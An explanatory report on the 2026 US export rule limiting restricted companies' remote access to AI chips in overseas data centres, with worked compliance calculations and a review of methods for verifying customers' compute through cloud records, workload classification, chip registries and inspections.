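Operators must also consider whom their customers work for. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that compute can be "for" a restricted company even if an unrestricted customer rents it. This happens when the customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. If a Korean studio rents 900 H100s to adapt a model for a Chinese retailer, the data centre supplying them needs a licence.

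The part about providing models could apply much more widely. A European developer that sells Chinese businesses access to its chatbot is arguably providing models to them, even if they don't rent any chips. It is unclear how much of the developer's rented compute would then count towards the limit. Cloud providers are therefore likely to ask developers outside China about their customers as well as their shareholders. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that operators may have to amend their contracts to get this information, and that their customers may in turn have to amend their own.

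### Licences and the exemption for recommender systems

BIS reviews licence applications for data centres case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. Since there is no presumption of approval or refusal, an operator cannot safely promise a Chinese customer capacity above the limit before BIS decides. BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a licence for particular items or customers, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022.

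The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as those used to select the products an online shop displays. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content, and anyone relying on the exemption must file a report with BIS. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that systems that include generative models do not qualify.

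If TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, rented 2,000 H100s to select videos for users, it could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also trained a video generator on the same chips at night. Law firms describe the rule for mixed sites differently. Holland & Knight says the exemption covers computing provided exclusively for recommender systems, which suggests that an operator could leave those chips out of its count and include only the rest. WilmerHale says it applies when the data centre provides computing power only for such a system, which might disqualify the whole site. An operator with both kinds of work should ask BIS before relying on the exemption.

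### A worked case: 800 chips for one Chinese group

Suppose a Dutch operator plans to rent 500 H100s at one site and 300 at another to two subsidiaries of the same Chinese parent. One subsidiary is registered in Singapore and the other in Ireland. The operator is ordering the servers now, and the rentals will start in January 2027.

The operator first checks whether its two sites are linked. BIS counts data centres as linked if physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This operator's software moves jobs between the sites and keeps copies of customers' data at both, so they are linked. An ordinary internet connection between two otherwise independent sites would probably not be enough.

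**How much compute will the customers have?** The operator then adds up the chips that the two subsidiaries can use:

500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000

300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600

7,916,000 + 4,749,600 = 12,665,600

The two sites together exceed 12 million TPP, though neither does alone. The operator would have to withhold 43 chips to stay within the limit, leaving 757.

**Who owns the customers?** The subsidiaries are registered in Singapore and Ireland, but they are still restricted customers because their ultimate parent is headquartered in China. If they belonged to two unrelated Chinese groups, it would be less certain that the operator must add their compute together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that BIS has not clearly settled whether operators must combine access given to separate restricted customers. BIS's own introduction to the rule refers in one place to compute supplied to "an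 entity" and in another to "companies". An operator that wants to avoid a dispute should combine them.

The operator must also look beyond a customer's ultimate parent. BIS expects its checks to show whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer, so that companies cannot escape the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. The checks would have to identify, for example, a start-up that has no parent company but gives a Chinese investor a veto over its decisions. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be treating control as part of the definition of an ultimate parent, in which case the start-up could itself count as a restricted company.

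**What must the supplier have on file?** The server supplier has to collect information about the operator's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The supplier therefore has to know two layers of customers, the data centre and the companies that rent from it. For this order, a useful file would contain:

- the names of both subsidiaries and the chain of ownership up to the Chinese parent
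- a description of how the operator checked that ownership
- the number and type of chips each subsidiary can use at each site
- an explanation of why the sites are or are not linked

BIS specifically mentions ownership and control. The supplier would need the other entries to repeat the calculation. Here the file shows that the shipment needs a licence, so the supplier must obtain one before delivering the servers.

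If the order had come from an operator without restricted customers, the supplier could usually ship to the Netherlands without a licence, but it would have to warn the operator about later changes. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the supplier must tell the recipient that restricted use above the limit needs a licence, and that whoever uses the chips that way must obtain it. This notice makes it hard for the operator to claim later that it did not know the rule.

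If an operator refuses to share its customer list because it is confidential, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, unless the supplier can resolve this warning sign before going ahead. An independent auditor might examine the list under a confidentiality agreement, but the supplier would still need enough detail to satisfy BIS. Without that detail, the supplier should not ship unless it has a licence. An operator with no Chinese customers would lose its delivery in the same way if it refused to answer.

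The Dutch operator could also redesign the service. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that restricted customers use. If the operator actually stopped the two sites from sharing work, each would fall below 12 million TPP. The customers would then have two small clusters instead of one larger one. The operator would still have to check whether they used most of either site, for reasons that go back to BIS's 2023 rule.

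### Operators that already serve restricted companies

Operators that were already providing restricted companies with a "significant" amount of computing before 19 November 2026 have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue. Applying by that date is not enough, so an operator should apply early and tell the customer that it may have to suspend the service. This 90-day period covers only these existing arrangements, although The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reported that the whole rule would take effect after 90 days.

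BIS leaves two points unclear. It does not define "significant", although it appears to mean more than 12 million TPP. It also says that operators without a licence will "face future export restrictions" but, as WilmerHale notes, does not identify which prohibition they would break by continuing. This may be because renting the same chips to the same customers does not change the chips' use and so is not a new transfer. BIS could still stop such an operator from receiving more chips, which would be a severe penalty for a growing data centre.

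Chinese AI companies tried to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the rule came out, according to Reuters, as cited by The Tech Portal. They may have gained little, because a contract signed before publication does not exempt the operator from the licence requirement. If the service had not started by then, the operator may not have the 90 days either.

### Shipments to five countries

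The rule's control on diversion requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The licence is required whatever the chips' intended use, and the 12 million limit does not apply. A Malaysian operator that serves only local hospitals therefore needs a licence for its Nvidia servers.

The National Law Review reports that when BIS decides on an application, it considers US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A careful operator could therefore find it harder to get a licence because of its government's record. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate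 evasion with import restrictions or a worse position in the export control system.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence, provided that the supplier reports the shipments every month. Each report must list:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
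- the product's name, stock number and export classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

The report is due on the first business day of the following month. A supplier that delivers servers on Monday 30 November 2026 must therefore report them the next day, so it needs to collect the information before shipping them.

The Straits Times expects this to create two tiers of operators in Singapore, since local companies will need licences and American cloud companies will not. The American companies' advantage is limited, however. Amazon could bring chips into Singapore without a country licence, but would still need a licence under section 744.24 to give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP.

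#### The United Arab Emirates

Law firms differ on whether the rule adds a sixth country. Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. BIS's summary names only the five countries, as do the accounts by WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The requirement for the Emirates is most likely an old one. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) lists the country among the destinations that needed a licence under the October 2023 rule. The AI Diffusion Rule then replaced such lists with a worldwide requirement, and Morrison Foerster says BIS has now restored the earlier requirements for the country groups involved. Whichever explanation is right, an exporter should assume it needs a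 licence for the Emirates. It should not rely on the exception for US-headquartered companies, which BIS describes as applying to the five countries, and should confirm with BIS whether any customer counts as preapproved.

### Chips made for foreign designers

The third control concerns companies that design their own chips. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed two of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the five countries or in a country that already faced licence requirements. These designers now generally need "approved" or "authorized" status.

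Foundries and packaging companies also need a licence to supply certain data centre chips to any destination if the chips are made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt Israeli designers that don't already have approval, because companies headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised. Among data centre operators, the change will mostly affect those that had planned to buy chips from a smaller designer whose deliveries stop.

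### BIS's claim about past rentals

BIS also claims some of these rentals were already illegal. Its October 2023 rule, in section 744.23, requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. BIS now says the requirement "is not, and has never been limited only to" exports that such companies receive. In its view, a shipment was also "for" a restricted company if that company bought the chips through someone else, or if it was the main remote user of the data centre, with more than half of the total compute.

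This test can apply where the new limit does not. If a data centre rents 60 of its 100 H100s to a Chinese company, the company gets less than 1 million TPP but uses 60% of the compute. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a Chinese company renting 2,000 of them would use only 2% of the compute but get almost 32 million TPP. Operators therefore have to check both the amount of compute a customer gets and the customer's share of the total.

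BIS tells companies to report themselves if they broke the older requirement. A supplier that equipped a Malaysian data centre in 2024 for a mainly Chinese customer now has to decide whether to report doing so, even though it had good reason to think this was lawful.

#### Whether companies had fair notice

American law limits an agency's power to punish companies for breaking a rule whose meaning they could not have known. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings against two broadcasters because the commission had not given them fair notice that their programmes broke its policy. Companies that supplied or ran data centres for Chinese customers could raise a similar objection.

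Several documents suggest that the October 2023 rule did not already cover every data centre with a mainly Chinese user. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), notes that BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Mondaq's 2023 summary of the October rule said its wording was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches, and did not mention renting. BIS's May 2025 policy statement on chips for cloud providers also depended on knowledge that a model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That condition would have been unnecessary for many of those providers if the October 2023 rule had already covered any data centre with a mainly Chinese user.

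The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a reasonable argument from the wording of its October 2023 rule. A shipment can be for someone who never receives it, and the word "for" would add little if it meant only the company at the delivery address. The 2009 advice can also fit this reading, because it concerned the service a cloud provider offers its users, while the 2023 rule concerned the earlier shipment of chips to the provider. BIS could therefore say that sending a chip abroad so that a Chinese company could rent it was an export, even though renting it out was not. When it announced the new rule, BIS presented it as a way to bring controls on remote access further into line with those on physical shipments.

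That argument is strongest where a Chinese company arranged the purchase and a data centre only took delivery. It is weaker for an operator that bought chips on its own account and later found that one customer used 55% of them. The 50% figure seems to have first appeared in 2026, so nobody could have applied it in 2024. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". A court would not have to accept those statements, because they are part of BIS's explanation of the rule, not of a regulation that was in force when the shipments were made. Companies should take the 50% test seriously for future shipments but get legal advice before reporting old ones.

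### Legal authority and the Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would expand the Export Control Reform Act to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of chips through cloud services. It has support from both parties, but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote about it on 18 November 2026. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

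BIS's authority is clearest when a supplier ships a chip to a foreign data centre, because that is an export in the ordinary sense. It is less clear when an operator abroad signs a contract with a new customer and BIS calls the change of use a transfer, since the chip neither moves nor changes owner. A challenger could argue that BIS would not have asked Congress for a power it already had. But agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, and courts usually read little into a bill that did not pass.

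A company would also find it hard to bring the question to court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's rules from the ordinary procedure for challenging agency action. It would probably have to claim that BIS had gone entirely beyond its powers, or wait until BIS tried to penalise it. The bill before Congress would remove most of the doubt about future rentals, but would not settle whether past ones were illegal. Without it, operators will still have to comply for now, because their suppliers are unlikely to risk a violation to test the theory.

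### Reactions from companies and governments

Few cloud providers seem to have commented publicly on the rule. Nvidia had lobbied against it, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. Nvidia would lose sales if overseas data centres lost their Chinese customers. But The Straits Times also suggests that the compliance burden could push companies in South-east Asia towards Chinese technology, just as Washington is trying to persuade the region to adopt American chips, cloud services and models.

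Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had taken opposing positions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for delaying action against Megaspeed. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." But BIS now has to decide on the licences and investigate violations. Case-by-case review gives it considerable room to be strict or lenient, so operators have reason to watch the first licence decisions closely.

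Two Singapore ministries responded within hours, saying they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring with US authorities how to give Singapore companies "trusted access" to chips. They also said Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' export controls. The statement neither opposed the rule nor promised to enforce it, which leaves Singapore room to negotiate easier licences for local operators.

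The week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could support Malaysian operators' licence applications, since BIS considers how well a country's own controls work.

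## Measuring a customer's compute from a cloud provider's records

The November 2026 rule depends on data centre operators knowing how much computing power each customer can use, which most already know because they charge for it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that governments use these business records more widely, to find out who is training very large models and to check the figures developers report. Neither the EU AI Act nor the US export rules require cloud providers to report each customer's total compute. But an agency or court with the right powers could demand the records, so a developer that rents its chips should assume that its provider could contradict the figures it reports.

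### What a provider can and cannot see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, describes what information cloud providers collect, based on their privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Give false details |
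| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Almost impossible |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Change how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Individual machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Change how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the most reliable source, since a customer cannot use chips it hasn't rented and the provider has its own reasons to count them correctly. Allocation logs show which machines each customer had, and the network layout determines which of them could have worked on the same job. Ten thousand chips on one fast network are well suited to training a single large model, while the same number in small groups across several countries are more likely to be running finished models for users.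 Providers also meter the data going in and out of a cluster, which can suggest whether machines elsewhere took part in the job.

A provider normally cannot see a customer's code or data, and its terms of service bar it from looking except for maintenance or when legally compelled. It may therefore know that a customer used 10,000 chips for three months without knowing whether the customer trained one model or twenty. It sees even less when it rents out "bare metal", machines where the customer runs all the software. The provider still controls the network, but it may have no software of its own on the machine to measure usage.

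Ansari, who rated the readiness of twenty hardware-level methods, considers billing records usable now. The main gap is that each provider has records only of its own machines.

### Proposals for using the records

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar scheme for companies that rent out computing power. The government would set a threshold in total operations, at first near the amount used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could convert each bill into operations without looking at the customer's work.

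A provider would usually learn of a very large order in advance, because customers negotiate such orders with its sales staff. For other customers, it would keep a running total of the compute they used and set warnings, for instance at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access.

The checks would cover the company's registration, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25% of it or substantially control it. The provider would also ask what the compute was for and whether the customer was subletting any. It would report customers that matched a government list of high-risk features, such as unclear funding or a request for far more compute than developers of the best current models typically use.

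Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, arguing that a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. US policy has since become stricter, but an official deciding on a licence under the November 2026 rule would still want most of the information that Egan and Heim's scheme collects.

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a larger role for providers, who would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them and help enforce the rules. If a developer declared that it was training several small models, none of them large enough to report, the provider would compare the declaration with the developer's pattern of use and could refer the case to a regulator if they did not match. The provider could also refuse to supply a very large cluster until the developer proved that it had notified the government. The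 paper suggests that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which would keep most customers' data out of government hands.

Providers can already close a customer's account, but they cannot block a particular model without inspecting the customer's code or data. They also have a commercial reason to be lenient, because the customers a regulator cares about are among those that spend the most. The paper therefore recommends spot checks on providers, and possibly licences.

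The most detailed accounting procedure comes from Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, who propose "compute provisioning audits" for customers above some level of use in high-risk countries. An audit has four steps:

1. The provider gathers its allocation logs and its billing or usage records, and links them to each customer.
2. It calculates each customer's compute from the number of chips, their peak speed, their active time and their utilisation. If it cannot measure utilisation, it uses a default figure or an estimate from power draw.
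3. It adds up the customer's jobs and compares them with the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends BIS or an accredited auditor each customer's total, with supporting records.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective and fairly intrusive, based on their judgement rather than tests. The provider carries out every step, so a dishonest provider could falsify the result unless someone inspected the original logs. Avellar and Grunewald rely on companies because BIS is short of staff and money, although the administration has requested $450 million for it in the 2027 fiscal year. The accredited auditors do not exist yet.

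### A ledger for one customer

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 accelerators for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, and the provider assumes 40% utilisation. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the hardware formula gives:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold but less than a third of California's and New York's. If the customer kept renewing the contract, a provider using Egan and Heim's warnings for a threshold of 10^26 would make these entries:

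| Day of the rental | Total so far | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10^25 FLOP | The EU threshold, if all the compute went into one model |
| 90 | 3.1 × 10^25 | End of the original contract |
| 145 | 5 × 10^25 | Warning at 50% |
| 232 | 8 × 10^25 | Warning at 80% |
| 290 | 10^26 | The Californian and New York threshold, after about 289 full days |

Twice-yearly audit reports would be too infrequent for this customer, which could pass the EU threshold within a month of one report and finish its 90-day run before the next.

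The total is an upper limit on the compute the customer could have used on any one model at this provider. The final model probably took less, because developers also run experiments and abandon some attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total compute may be two to four times the compute used in the actual training. By that estimate, the final model in this example took between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU threshold falls inside that range, so the provider could not tell whether the model had passed it.

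The ledger can also be too low, because the developer may have started from another company's weights or generated its training data elsewhere, and the European Commission normally counts the compute used for both. Even so, a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP to the Commission after renting this cluster would have to explain what it did with the other 2.2 × 10^25. It would be sensible for the developer to log experiments and failed runs from the start, since the provider's records cannot show which jobs those were.

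### Why capacity and total compute can diverge

A customer can exceed the US export limit, which measures capacity, and stay below the EU threshold, which measures total work. If 758 chips like those in the ledger, just enough to exceed the US limit, ran for a year at 40% utilisation, they would perform:

758 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

If a restricted company used these chips at a foreign data centre, its provider would need a licence from the first day, even though the company would use just under 10^25 FLOP in a year. A company that rented 10,000 chips for five days would have more than thirteen times the capacity the US limit allows, but would use only about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

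Provisioning audits would therefore also need to list each customer's highest capacity to be useful under the November rule. Avellar and Grunewald wrote before BIS issued the rule, and had in mind a possible limit on the total FLOP that foreign providers could sell to non-US customers. If a half-yearly report listed 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for a Chinese customer, the provider might have supplied 758 chips for the whole period or 10,000 chips for two weeks. The same allocation logs would show which it was, so adding the highest capacity to the report would take the provider little extra work.

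### Telling training from inference

If chip-hours alone are not enough, a provider can try to work out what kind of job the chips were doing, which researchers call workload classification. Large training runs use thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, the chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little data passes between the cluster and the internet. Inference for the public tends to rise and fall with demand, and it continually sends answers to users.

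*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers first list the few kinds of cluster they sell that could train a frontier model. They would then run jobs of known types on each kind, record the readings and use them to train a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs into categories. Customers would declare what they were doing, and staff would follow up when the classifier's result contradicted the declaration or was inconclusive.

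In the studies the paper reviews, classifiers distinguished between AI workloads with about 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, so the data were tidier than a commercial provider's would be. According to the paper, even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Those studies did not involve customers trying to hide anything. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether training could be detected when it was disguised. The researchers sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. These readings do not reveal the customer's code or data. Over about 117 chip-hours, the researchers ran ordinary training, inference and non-AI jobs, then disguised training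 in twenty ways, for example by mixing it with inference, slowing the chips or imitating cryptocurrency mining.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. When one disguise was left out of its training, its accuracy on that disguise averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% including attacks designed after studying earlier versions of the classifier. Against the hardest disguises, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Training a model is hard to conceal completely because the operations that work backwards through the model use extra energy. A customer can spread that work out or mix it with other jobs, but this usually slows training.

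The largest machines in these tests had eight chips, so the results may not hold for a cluster of 10,000. The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06% of jobs that were not training. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 303 others, so about three out of four alarms would be false. In the study's data, where well over half the runs were training, more than 97% of alarms were correct. A provider could reduce false alarms by checking only customers with thousands of chips, or by requiring stronger evidence before it raises an alarm.

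Tampering with the chips' readings is also a risk. A cloud provider can generally prevent its customers from doing this, but an operator under suspicion could alter the readings itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests building the measurement into the hardware, so that a regulator could be more confident that a report came from the chips in question.

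Another possibility is to measure power from outside the chip. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from the power draw of a single Nvidia H200. But *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five non-training loads that imitated the rhythm of training, and its classifiers labelled all five as training. An operator could run such decoys to discredit a monitor.

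Even with a perfect classifier, a provider that added up only the jobs labelled as training could miss a good part of the compute that counts under the law. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which looks like inference, but the Commission counts that work towards a model's training compute. It usually counts the generation of private synthetic data too.

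### Unknown utilisation, split workloads and private data centres

The 40% utilisation in the ledger was an assumption, and few providers could replace it with an exact figure. At 30% the customer would have used 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% it would have used 3.9 × 10^25. Instruments that show whether a chip is busy do not reveal its utilisation, because a chip can be busy all the time and still run far below its peak speed. Counters inside the chip give a better estimate, but the provider may need the manufacturer's tools to read them. Power draw is less useful than these counters because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

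Compute estimates also depend on the peak speed assumed for each chip. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the 16-bit peak speed the European Commission uses for the H100, the same chips would perform almost 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, so about 38,000 would be enough for the run.

A provider can still set an upper limit on a customer's compute. Even at full peak speed, the 10,000 chips in the ledger could perform no more than 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so the customer could not have reached 10^26 on them. If the chips used 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, however, the limit would double and the provider could no longer rule that out. A regulator deciding which customers to question should therefore assume high utilisation by default and let customers correct the figure with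 their own logs.

Splitting work among providers is harder to deal with. Suppose the customer rents 10,000 chips from each of three companies in turn, for 97 days each, and copies the partly trained model from one to the next. Together the chips would perform about 10^26 operations, but each provider would record only about 3.4 × 10^25, too little to set off even the 50% warning. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, since all three would notice a customer using 10,000 chips at once.

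The paper also argues that splitting a run would be impractical for the next generation of models. If those models need ten times the threshold compute, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with large enough clusters. This argument is strong for a run of 10^27 operations but weak for one just above 10^26, as the three-provider example shows. It also doesn't apply to the US capacity limit, which a Chinese company can apparently avoid by renting modest numbers of chips from several unconnected operators.

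To catch these cases, providers would have to compare their customers. Banks in the United States already exchange information about suspected money laundering, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar platform for cloud companies. Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals would be telling each other who their largest customers are and how much they buy. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what providers may share, and point out that US competition authorities have accepted well-designed exchanges of information about cyber threats. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. This would work only if the customer used the same name with both providers, or if both had traced its ownership correctly.

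A developer that owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, can still keep records of its compute, but they aren't an independent check because the developer and the provider are the same company. There is a milder version of this problem when a provider has invested in a developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon has in Anthropic, because the provider then has less reason to report the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Until governments adopt measures like these, a company that rents its chips is easier to check than a larger rival that owns them.

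### Privacy, cost and legal authority

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that reports on customers' compute use could expose sensitive information about people and companies. Supporters reply that the proposals concern a small number of large companies, and that European data protection law mainly protects individuals. This reply is fair for chip-hours but less convincing for ownership checks, because Egan and Heim's list includes owners' birth dates, nationalities and home addresses.

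Privacy would be a bigger concern if governments extended the checks to inference. Ansari notes that a training customer typically commits to a long job, while inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. Monitoring those requests would reveal much more about individual users.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. A competitor could use the size and timing of a training run to predict when a new model will be released. Several large cloud providers develop their own models, but they already hold their customers' billing records, so the added risk comes mainly from passing those records to governments or other providers. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment. A customer might eventually use it to prove one fact, such as how much compute a run used, without revealing its code or data. *Governing Through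 the Cloud* cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, and a rule requiring American cloud providers to report European customers to the US government could face similar challenges. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that when a customer is in a closely allied country, providers report to that country's government, which would then share some of the information.

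If banking is a guide, the checks could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expected compute checks to cost far less, since only a handful of models would have passed their proposed threshold in 2023 and the providers concerned were large companies. But they expected the number of customers above the threshold to grow, and tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in 2026. A government that wants to keep the scheme small would have to raise the threshold from time to time. Otherwise smaller cloud companies would bear much of the same fixed cost as Amazon or Microsoft, spread over fewer customers.

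Customers might also move to providers in countries without such checks. Egan and Heim propose international agreement, backed if necessary by a threat to withhold American chips. That threat is credible only while the chips have no good substitute.

The lack of clear legal authority is the most serious obstacle in the United States. *Governing Through the Cloud* expresses doubt that the Defense Production Act, which BIS used as the basis for its 2024 proposal to require reports from developers, is enough for continuous reporting and verification. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers transactions with foreign persons and requires a declared national emergency. Egan and Heim thought an executive order could establish their scheme for cloud providers, though companies that use their own data centres would probably require additional authority. Executive Order 14110 took some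 steps in this direction before it was revoked.

Export law offers a narrower route. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can attach conditions on cloud services to its chip export licences, so it could require a foreign data centre to keep a ledger and submit to audits in return for its hardware. BIS can't impose these conditions on a data centre in Texas that buys its chips at home. Congress would probably have to pass a law before a regulator could receive regular reports from the providers of American developers who train there.

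## Checking the records against chips, power and sites

A cloud provider that wants to hide a customer's work can falsify its billing records, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to contradict it. To check their figures, an authority needs evidence the companies do not control. It can trace the chips, visit the building, read the electricity meter, study satellite images or hear from workers at the site. Governments have rarely used these methods systematically for AI chips. But in November 2026 Malaysia announced a disclosure law for data centres, and by early December the US Congress was close to requiring chipmakers to track the chips they export.

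### Two reviews of what is ready

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy divides twenty hardware-level methods into seven for monitoring how people use computing power, six for verifying what companies claim and seven for enforcing limits. It rates each method as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), in need of research and development, or speculative. Eight methods have at least one version that is deployable now. Several have two ratings because a simple version works today but a version that could withstand a determined opponent does not.

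In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald reviewed ten methods for checking chip exports, all of which they think BIS could introduce within about a year. The table shows the ratings for the methods that test a record against something physical.

| Method | Readiness (April taxonomy) | Ability to detect violations (September review) | Access needed (September review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents and trade data | Deployable now | Low | Not invasive |
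| Chip registry | Near-term | Not rated | Not rated |
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Not rated | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Short-notice requests to return a chip | Not rated | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location checks by response time | Near-term | High | Not invasive |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection | Not rated | Not rated |
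| Metering on the chip | Needs research and development | Not rated | Not rated |

Both sets of ratings are based on judgement rather than tests. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining methods, for example by running location checks continuously, confirming them periodically by video, and saving site visits for risky exports or suspicious results. Ansari finds that the methods rivals would most need to verify a treaty, such as on-chip metering, are the least mature. An agency that only wants to check exporters and domestic companies can already do a lot.

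### Sales records and chip registries

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. An auditor can pick a random sample of chips and trace them through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records, but a smuggler can forge this paperwork. Tracing also becomes harder with each resale. Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips, and a US agency usually needs a foreign government's help to see a foreign reseller's files.

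A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every transfer. If a provider reported on 4,000 chips and the registry showed 10,000 at its sites, the regulator would know to ask about the other 6,000. BIS has no such registry. Its licence applications and export filings show how many chips it authorised and how many a customer received over time, but not how many the customer still has. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centres it has approved in advance as "validated end users". Other operators would be wise to keep a list of serial numbers by rack, since an inspector will probably ask for one first.

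### Inspections and return requests

An inspector can confirm that the chips on a list are in the building and switched on. Inspection needs no new technology, but the operator has to let the inspector in, and an American inspector abroad generally needs the host government's consent. Inspections are also slow and expensive, and they provide little evidence of what the chips did before the visit.

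Operators can also stage what inspectors see. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check the credentials of the people they meet and confirm that the equipment runs. A stronger test is to verify a working chip's identity using the secret key stored inside it, because copying a sticker does not reproduce the key.

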